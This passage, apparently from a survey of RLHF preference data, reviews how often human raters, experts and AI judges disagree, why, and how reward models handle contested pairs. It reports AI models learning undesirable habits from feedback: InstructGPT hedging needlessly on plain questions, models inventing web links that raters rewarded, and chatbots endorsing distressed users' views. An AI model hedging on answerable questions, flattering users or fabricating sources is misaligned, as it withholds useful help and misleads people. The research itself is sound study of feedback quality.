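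The table compares these projects with two later ones, *Safe RLHF* (2023) and *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models. The last column corrects for agreement by chance, which it assumes to be 50%.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
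| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | Crowdworkers with each other | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | Crowdworkers with each other | 69% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | Crowdworkers with each other | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | Students with each other | 70% | 0.40 |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | Students with each other | 86% | 0.72 |

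Some disagreement comes from how the question is framed. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference, because the overall question left each of them to decide how much weight to give safety relative to helpfulness. Agreement also varies with the kind of task. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, agreement averaged 67% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 task categories.

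A project can publish such figures only if it collects more than one label for the same comparison. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one so that they could cover more comparisons, although taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Projects that do collect several labels may not release them. The two large datasets discussed next were originally released with only combined labels, and the public version of one left out the examples on which raters disagreed most, which made the raters appear to agree more than they did.

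### What divided the raters in two large datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether the two were equal or one was slightly or much better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a person's two scores as a preference. They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference.

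By this definition, raters' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters had strong preferences on both sides for 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The overall percentages depend partly on the number of raters, because each additional rater makes a split more likely. If each rater independently picks the better response 80% of the time, three raters will split on 48% of pairs and four raters on 59%.

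Zhang and colleagues measured chance-corrected agreement of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They used a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap between "slightly better" and "equal" counts one-sixteenth as much as a gap between "A is much better" and "B is much better". Small disagreements are therefore not the main reason the values are low.

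The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset to find out why raters disagreed. They listed ten causes in four groups: unclear prompts, response style, refusals and errors. The table gives the share of contested pairs affected by seven of the ten. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
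| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

One unclear prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself in a sentence or two, as an actor might. In the other, it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Raters can also disagree over style. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, raters had to choose between 356 words of considerations and a 53-word reply that it depends on the person.

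Raters disagreed about a refusal when a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there were none, and the other offered some. Raters can also disagree when some of them miss an error. In an example from number theory, a user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a certain mathematical group, and one response proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers instead. A rater who had forgotten or never learned what the sieve does could easily miss the mistake.

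Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error, and that factors such as length, complexity or unclear prompts play a part in over 75% of cases. This probably understates how much raters' limited knowledge matters, because the researchers identified the causes by reading the examples, where a difference in length is easier to see than a rater's ignorance.

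Suppose a long explanation of a tax rule contains a mistake and a short one is correct. A rater who doesn't know the rule may choose the long one because it looks thorough, while an accountant chooses the short one. A researcher who also missed the mistake would attribute the disagreement to different preferences about length. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain because the researchers' agreement with each other about the causes, corrected for chance, was just under 0.6.

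### How reward models score contested pairs

The Bradley–Terry formula gives two responses equal scores when raters split evenly between them, whether every rater finds the responses equally good or half love one and half love the other. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse, because they often gave very unequal scores to pairs that raters disagreed on.

One reward model was trained on raters' combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. When raters agreed on which of two responses was better, the model scored the two 1.57 points apart on average. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was still 1.34 points. This may be partly because a majority vote hides whether a win was narrow or unanimous. But models trained on every individual label also failed to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. RLHF with such a reward model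 would push the policy nearly as hard towards a response that only some raters prefer as towards one that they all prefer.

The alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose is a distributional reward model, which gives each response a bell curve of possible scores. The curve's mean, μ, represents the average opinion, and its standard deviation, σ, represents how far raters differ. The difference between responses A and B then follows a bell curve too, with

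mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for the fact that a rater will tend to judge similar responses alike. A difference of less than half a point in either direction means a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 points means a slight preference, and anything larger means a strong one.

Suppose two pairs both have an average difference of zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie and 45% will have strong preferences, half in each direction. A standard reward model would score both pairs the same way.

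On MultiPref, the distributional model and a standard model both picked the response raters preferred about 66% of the time. The researchers also tested how well each model could spot disputes, by giving it one strongly contested pair and one that raters agreed on and checking which it rated as more contested. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The standard model was right 46% of the time and the distributional model 62%. A similar, earlier method from Siththaranjan and colleagues was right 55% of the time, but it picked the preferred response only 53% of the time.

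The new method detects disagreements between raters better than chance, but it still misses many. It also doesn't show why raters disagree. If half of them believe a false claim, the spread of scores looks the same as if half of them liked bullet points.

AI judges also tend to pick a winner in contested pairs. One did so in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs, compared with 73.1% of agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on an AI judge. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse. The judge favoured compliance every time, so a model trained to refuse such requests would lose points.

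Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train AI judges to predict what share of people would prefer each response. The judge states a probability p that a person will prefer response B, then learns one person's choice y, which is 1 for B and 0 for A. Its reward is

1 − (p − y)²

If 80% of people prefer B, a judge that outputs 0.8 gets an average reward of 0.84, while one that outputs 1 gets 0.80. The judge therefore does best by outputting the true share, even though it is scored against only one person's choice at a time. When both methods used 50,000 labels, this one did better with one label on each of 50,000 prompts than ordinary training did with ten labels on each of 5,000.

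That is promising for projects that can collect only one label per comparison. But Li and colleagues had no large set of human labels, so they had a Gemini model answer as a series of randomly chosen characters. A judge that learns from one AI model's answers may not learn how people's answers vary.

### Labels that express no preference

Distributional models treat a dissenting label as an opinion worth recording. Ghafouri and colleagues object that some labels don't reflect an opinion, and that researchers should identify those that do before deciding how to combine labels. They sort raters' responses into four types.

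| Type of response | What lies behind it | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Ask the same question again later and see whether the answer changes | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Change the wording but not the meaning | Ask a better question and interpret the answer with caution |
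| Measurement artefact | Confusion, carelessness or a different reading of the criterion | Swap the order of the responses, and study how different people interpret the criterion | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though possibly not a settled one | Check that the answer survives all these changes | Train on it, and preserve disagreements |

Besides the non-attitudes described earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues found 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine but unsettled preference among PRISM's inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges. In one case of a constructed preference, the same person rated a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In one of the artefacts, a rater gave scores of 1 and 47 to a reply that only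 repeated the user's prompt.

The researchers classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but none of the cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. This result is less informative than it looks, because they classed responses as non-attitudes partly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about the content, which made small talk likely to qualify.

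The test of wording used PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings. On three pairs of prompts treated as equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. On four other pairs, where one prompt was clearly worse, people rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points 7.9% of the time. Seven pairs are too few to support a general estimate, and one researcher decided which were equivalent.

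It is also unclear how often individual raters are inconsistent. The paper's main text reports that in 19.9% of similar pairs in PRISM, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart. An appendix reports 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger pool of pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency when they found that leaving out inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random group of prompts. To get the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with a rating of 50 out of 100 as the cut-off.

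According to the paper's appendix, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Even 11% would matter for safety training.

A bigger concern is that the measure may count attentive raters as inconsistent. Two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a person who rates one at 10 and the other at 90 may be paying attention. That person still looks less consistent than someone who reacts to the word "privacy" and rates both at 80.

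The closest evidence on whether removing such raters would improve a reward model comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who saw no improvement after dropping the labelers who agreed least with others. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than discarding them.

### Differences of value

Other researchers think the main danger is treating sincere disagreement as bad data. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) studies disagreement about safety as a form of diversity. It uses 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers had 123 Americans, chosen for a mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, rate every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. They then removed 19 raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same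 label, leaving 104.

These raters often disagreed, and their backgrounds explained part of the disagreement. It is hard to say which group had the most internal agreement, because Latine raters did on one measure and White raters did on two others.

One of the company's trust and safety experts also judged each conversation, and five more experts checked that judgment. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert's on 34% of conversations. On 30%, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, while the reverse happened on 4%.

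Random mistakes can't explain a gap like this. If each of 104 people independently had a 60% chance of giving the right verdict, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Either the crowd had a more lenient standard than the experts or it failed to notice harms that the experts saw. The experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so their verdicts partly reflect company policy. Failing to recognise a false medical claim is a mistake, but finding the policy too strict is not. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from error and poor task design.

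Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that asking for a single best response can hide how many responses people find acceptable. They recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and used prompts based on Malaysian online discussions of religion, language, work and other subjects. For each prompt, three participants judged the same three AI responses, accepting as many as they liked and giving a short reason for each decision. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority.

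Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they saw, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, which is close to the 79% observed. We therefore can't tell from the 79% whether the participants were careful people with broad views or were easy to please.

The written reasons are better evidence. On a question about a village proverb, all three people accepted a response that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. Training on the winner alone would discard the second response. But one acceptable response can still be worse than another, and a preference comparison is meant to measure that difference.

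Chua and colleagues also give an example of a factual question on which two well-informed people could disagree, the date of Malaysia's independence. It could reasonably be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater who marks one date as wrong has not necessarily made a mistake about history, so low agreement on this question would not be a measure of the raters' competence.

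Stiennon and colleagues publish a similar case from their summarisation project. In the original post, a woman described her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, and problems with her bridesmaids. One summary covered both subjects but wrongly said that she was unsure whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. The labelers had been told to consider both accuracy and coverage of the whole post, with no hard and fast rules for trading one off against the other.

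Discussion can resolve some of these disagreements. The researchers on that project agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. Presumably some of them had overlooked something or applied a criterion differently from their colleagues. Discussion can also make people defer to whoever is most confident, so the 95% doesn't show that they all reached the right answer.

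### Mistakes and moods that raters share

Raters can also agree because they have all missed the same flaw. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The crowdworkers still often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Clicking a link is one of the easiest ways to check a response, but links make a response look well supported, and few people seem to have clicked them. If two raters both choose a response because of its fake links, they raise the project's agreement rate and teach the model to invent links.

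Working conditions could also lead raters to make the same errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend weeks reading distressing material may start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and approval. Raters who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same material, might all shift this way at once. They would still agree with one another, so measuring their agreement would not reveal the shift.

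Even a small effect can matter. If raters give 20% of labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, a pair that would otherwise split evenly splits 53% to 47% in that response's favor. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a score lead of about 0.12. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the optimal policy would be about 11 times as likely to give the comforting response as the other, if the starting model gave them equally often. Actual training would probably produce a much smaller ratio.

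Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that psychological strain leads raters to prefer comforting responses. Most of what is known about strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and outsiders can't see whether the same people also compare chatbot responses. The paper therefore proposes an audit in which developers could use timestamps and records of recent tasks to check whether a rater's choices drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts. Outside researchers could check whether models have become more comforting mainly on prompts about distress and loneliness. If models have become equally warm on every subject, a general preference for friendliness would be the simpler explanation.

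In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues ran a basic check for drift in labelers' preferences. They included comparisons between human-written summaries and an early model's summaries in most batches of work, and tracked how often labelers preferred each kind. The rate stayed roughly constant. But those labelers were reading ordinary Reddit posts and news articles, so the result is weak evidence about people who rate conversations about abuse or suicide.

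## Whether expert raters give better feedback

Developers can hire subject experts to catch errors that other raters miss. This should work best when raters lack only knowledge of the subject. Experts can still interpret instructions differently from one another or hold different values, and their time is expensive, so developers can afford fewer judgements from them.

### What trained raters notice

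Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied chatbot replies to people in distress. They took about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They looked for three groups of behaviour in the replies: soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's own interpretation of events.

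Two AI judges found that the friend and the therapist were both more soothing than the default. But the friend endorsed the user's view more and reframed it less than the therapist did. Endorsement is sometimes right, for instance when someone has treated the user unfairly, but it can entrench a mistaken and upsetting view.

The researchers showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults to see what they would notice, and about three people rated each reply. Two raters with clinical training, from a university counselling programme, independently coded 60 of the same replies. The table shows how often a majority of lay raters matched the trained raters when the two trained raters agreed, and then the agreement within each group. The two agreement columns use different statistics, but 1 means perfect agreement in both.

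| Behaviour | Lay majority saw it when both trained raters did | Lay majority saw nothing when neither trained rater did | Agreement between trained raters | Agreement between lay raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters saw, even though the questionnaire asked about it directly. They also found the three styles about equally helpful, with average ratings of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model trained on such ratings would do little to encourage endorsement, but it would also do little to reduce it in a model that already endorsed too much.

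With only 30 instances, the lay raters' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The comparison also favours the trained raters, because it counts only behaviour that both of them marked, so each automatically scores 100%. Since they agreed only moderately about endorsement, a third trained rater would probably have missed some of the 30 too. The study shows that lay raters overlook things that trained people can see, but not how much better a newly hired clinician would do.

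An earlier study, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), compared experts, crowdworkers and language models on a similar task. It used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions from four sets of criteria. One question, for example, was whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice.

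On the median question, the three experts' chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.58. The model Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' median ratings just as well, at 0.60. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less, although the paper gives their median agreement as 0.33 in one place and 0.20 in another. Crowdworkers also gave more generous ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

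In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. At least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations from that dataset that the experts found dismissive. No two experts disagreed in that way. The crowdworkers for another of the datasets still fell short of the experts after an hour of training.

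However, in one dataset that included ratings from the people receiving support, the crowd agreed with those people more than the experts did on six of nine questions, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the recipients were both simply generous, which would make their ratings look alike. Even so, an expert is the better judge of whether a reply follows the principles of good listening, but only the recipient knows whether it made them feel understood, so the right rater depends on what the developer wants to know.

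### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Experts who see the same things in a response can still disagree about whether it is good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people with problems such as psychosis, depression and addiction. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, with a written description of each point. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings.

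The researchers measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.09 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which concerns how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits, to 0.30 for active listening. They followed the convention that anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the reliability, but only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

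The psychiatrists disagreed substantially about every subject, and somewhat more about the most dangerous ones. The average deviation among the three ratings was largest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, at 0.60 points each, followed by self-harm at 0.57. It was smallest for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.46. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale.

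In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different ideas of what a good response should do. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe response could fail if it was cold enough to make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C put more weight on the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually doesn't know.

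These outlooks explain the low agreement about boundaries. C gave a high score only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and C scored 332 of the 360 a 2. A, who gave scores of 3, 4 and 5, was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. If A gives a response 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's view.

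Some of this disagreement would disappear in an ordinary preference comparison. A rater who scores every response two points lower than a colleague still picks the same one from each pair. On boundaries, C would have found most pairs equal rather than preferring the response A rejected. The outlooks would conflict more directly if raters had to choose between a warm response that keeps someone talking and a cautious one that sends them straight to a crisis line. Jafari and colleagues didn't collect comparisons, so their data can't show how often raters would disagree in this way.

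The study has other limits. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, it can't separate the effect of an outlook from one person's habits. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every response only once, so the study couldn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist's own ratings were. The interviews took place after the ratings, so some of the explanations may be rationalisations.

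The paper also describes its scales for potential harm inconsistently. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but the results section treats C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger. If the methods section is right, C considered the responses safe but poorly done.

Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur among qualified people, and they call for more panels before anyone generalises. It would not be surprising if other panels also disagreed. When researchers tested the current American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, chance-corrected agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, even though those clinicians were assessing real patients.

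### Criteria that are hard to write down

If experts apply different standards, a developer could ask each of them to write theirs down. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps a model imitate them. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, judging six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They later described their professional background and criteria, and explained how they would score some examples.

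The researchers tried to make a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict each expert's exact scores. One method was model editing, which changes selected internal numbers in a model to insert particular information. When they inserted only an expert's background, the model matched 20% to 39% of scores, depending on the expert. Adding the expert's written criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 percentage points, and raised it for one. Adding the worked examples didn't help either.

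Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may not match how they scored. Another possible cause is that the model, with only eight billion parameters, may have been poor at applying written criteria. The researchers tried no other model, so their result is weak evidence that a more capable one would have the same trouble.

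Experts can also change their minds. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one point. Those percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are little evidence of how common such changes are. But they illustrate why a model that imitates an expert can't be expected to match the expert's exact scores much more often than the expert would when scoring the same proposals again.

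### Who counts as an expert

People with the same degree can know very different amounts about a particular question, because a degree covers a wide field. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* with five experts, four of whom had PhDs. The experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports by deep-research systems, which search the scientific literature and write long answers with citations.

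In the main part of the study, two experts agreed on only 55% of pairs. The figure is low partly because the researchers counted a disagreement whenever one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Experts also find it harder to agree when the reports are similar in quality, and several of the six systems were similar in quality.

The researchers then varied how well the experts knew the questions. Four of the five experts served as near-experts, judging reports on computer-science questions they had picked from an existing list for being in or close to their field. All five served as deep experts, judging reports on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. An AI judge's scores matched the near-experts' overall preferences on 65% of 60 pairs of reports, but matched the deep experts' on only 57% of 75 pairs.

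Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge is a better substitute for a general researcher than for a specialist. They may be right, but chance could easily produce an eight-point gap with so few pairs. The pattern also did not hold for judgments of whether each paragraph was relevant to the question, where the AI judge agreed with deep experts 55% of the time and with near-experts 43% of the time.

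In a follow-up on relevance, the researchers showed the experts cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them, along with its reasons. Near-experts and deep experts both insisted on their own verdicts in 15% to 17% of cases. But near-experts were more likely to switch to the AI judge's verdict, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion. Near-experts may be easier to persuade, though the study can't show whether they were right to change their minds.

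Developers who recruit raters online often have to rely on what raters say about themselves. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) found that these self-descriptions can be useless. Annotators read Reddit comments and decided whether the word "they" referred to a group, to nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person. The table gives the share of answers that matched Hartmann's own labels. The majority vote combines the self-declared experts and the local students.

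| Who answered | Number of people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who claimed no expertise | 25 | 69.0% |
| Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Local students who had done well in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |
| Majority vote | 48 | 86.2% |
| Best language model, Kimi K3 | – | 94.5% |

The crowdworkers were all native English speakers, while the local students had learned English as a second language. Hartmann suspects that the recruitment site's label "English language" didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. Someone who merely speaks and writes English well could reasonably have ticked that box.

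Choosing students by their performance seems to have worked better, but there were only seven of them, so their advantage over the crowdworkers could be due to chance. Two had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped. Still, one of the seven was right 95.7% of the time, more often than any language model in the study. A short test on questions with known answers would have identified that person, but asking about their background might not have.

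Such a test relies on the known answers being right. In Hartmann's study, the instructions classed "they" as plural when it referred to "everyone" or "no one". Many annotators chose the generic category instead, perhaps because those words take a singular verb. Their comments convinced Hartmann that the categories were inconsistent and needed revising. The language models tended to follow the instructions as written, so they matched the official key more often.

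### When the answer key is wrong

A capable model can reveal mistakes by the experts who test it. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Each problem had a definite answer that was hard to guess, and the researchers usually turned that answer into a number so a program could check it.

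The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access and calculation tools, at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer. The system's final score was 49 out of 50. The remaining problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and solving it required a loose reading of some terms in the question.

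These specialists wrote problems in their own fields and could work without the time pressure that most raters face. Their mistakes were found because the model's answers gave someone a reason to check again.

Errors were much more common in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in many fields. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit some of the exam's physics questions. They started with 202 text-only questions and picked out the 98 on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong.

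| Cause of the apparent error | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 86 |
| Automatic grader rejected a correct answer | 4 |
| Model was wrong | 8 |

If the auditors are right, at least 86 of the 202 questions (43%) were faulty, and there may be more among the 104 that nobody audited. Removing the 86 raised the model's average score from 47% to 79%. Some had a wrong expert answer, while others were ambiguous or left out an assumption that the answer depended on. For example, a question from another physics test in the same audit asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

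Other audits have found similar problems elsewhere in the exam. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the exam's defects by whether they lie in the question, the answer or the worked solution. The defects include questions that later theoretical results have made invalid, incomplete answers, and solutions that assume what they are supposed to prove.

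Haste may help explain how these faults got through. Reviewers spent only three to five minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer if checking would take more than five (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The hired readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had about as long for each question. The organisers later offered rewards for finding errors and removed all those correctly flagged, according to an update on Scale AI's website (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The later audits suggest that many others remained.

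The auditors looked only at questions the model had failed, so the 86 out of 98 doesn't measure how often experts get answers wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers in a key are wrong and that a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model gets half of the other 90 right, it appears to fail 55 questions, and errors in the key account for 18% of them. If it gets 98% of the 90 right, it appears to fail about 12, and errors in the key account for 85%. The experts are equally accurate in both cases, but their mistakes make up a larger share of the apparent failures when the model is better.

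The auditors could also have made mistakes. They read the model's responses as well as the official solutions, and the experiments with human judges showed that a fluent argument can easily persuade someone who is short of time. This is less of a worry in physics than in a reading exercise, because an auditor with the right specialism can redo a calculation.

A faulty key does more damage in training than in testing. Ansari and colleagues warn that if developers reward a model for matching the key, they penalise it for answering correctly where the key is wrong. A faulty key also misleads developers who use gold labels to select raters. If 10% of the gold labels are wrong, a rater who never makes a mistake scores 90%, while one who makes all the same mistakes as the key's writer scores 100%.

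### Questions that more checking can settle

The physicists' mistakes were fairly easy to correct once someone noticed them, because the specialists could go back through the calculation and find the error. But one of the psychiatrists told the researchers, "There's no blood test for a good response." If a model disagreed with all three psychiatrists, they could not check a calculation to see who was right.

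If two experts disagree on a question with a checkable answer, at least one of them is wrong, and it is worth paying someone to find the error. On questions of professional judgement, though, experts may disagree even when they all understand the case fully. Hiring more of them would show how the profession is divided, but the developer would still have to choose whose standard the model should follow.

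Most real tasks contain both kinds of question. In the study of research reports, judging whether a source supports a claim is largely a matter of checking. When Hwang and colleagues made sure the experts and the AI judge were examining the same claims, agreement rose to 69% on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% on whether individual citations were relevant to it. The experts' overall preferences were more personal. One expert's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another gave much more weight to citations.

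The experts on empathy likewise agreed well about whether a supporter had asked questions, with median agreement of about 0.7 on both versions of that item. They agreed much less, with a median of 0.29, about whether the supporter had communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Deciding whether someone conveyed understanding takes more interpretation than finding a question in a transcript.

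Asking experts separately about the facts and the standard they apply can show what they disagree about. Anyone can check whether a chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI, and Psychiatrists A and C would presumably have agreed on that for nearly every response. They disagreed about whether the reminder was necessary. They were asked only for a score out of five on boundaries, which combined the fact and the standard in one number.

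Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating, and that developers label each rating with the rater's outlook. A developer building a crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose priorities suit that service. Deciding which experts to favour is harder for the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, who doesn't know whether the next user is in danger or curious about ways to cope with stress.

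Before calculating anything, even theoretical physicists have to judge which problems are worth solving and when to give up on one for a simpler version. Chandra and colleagues find current AI systems much weaker at this kind of judgement, and say that the problems these systems propose often dwell on details a physicist would find uninteresting. This is an impression from their own work, and they acknowledge that physicists are far from agreeing on what makes a problem interesting.

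## What developers and raters have reported from practice

The three psychiatrists had 90 minutes to discuss their scales before they rated anything. People who rate commercial models work under conditions that companies choose and seldom publish. Outsiders learn about those conditions, and their effect on models, from developers' accounts of their own mistakes, leaked documents and interviews with workers. These sources can't isolate the ratings' effect on a model, because none compares it with a model trained on better ratings.

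### Instructions that taught the wrong habit

InstructGPT often hedged on questions that had a plain answer. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density before mentioning that the pumpkin might crack, fall over or disintegrate. Ouyang and colleagues think the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect the hedging came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labelers may then have preferred responses that hedged, which would have trained the reward model to score hedging highly and the policy to hedge.

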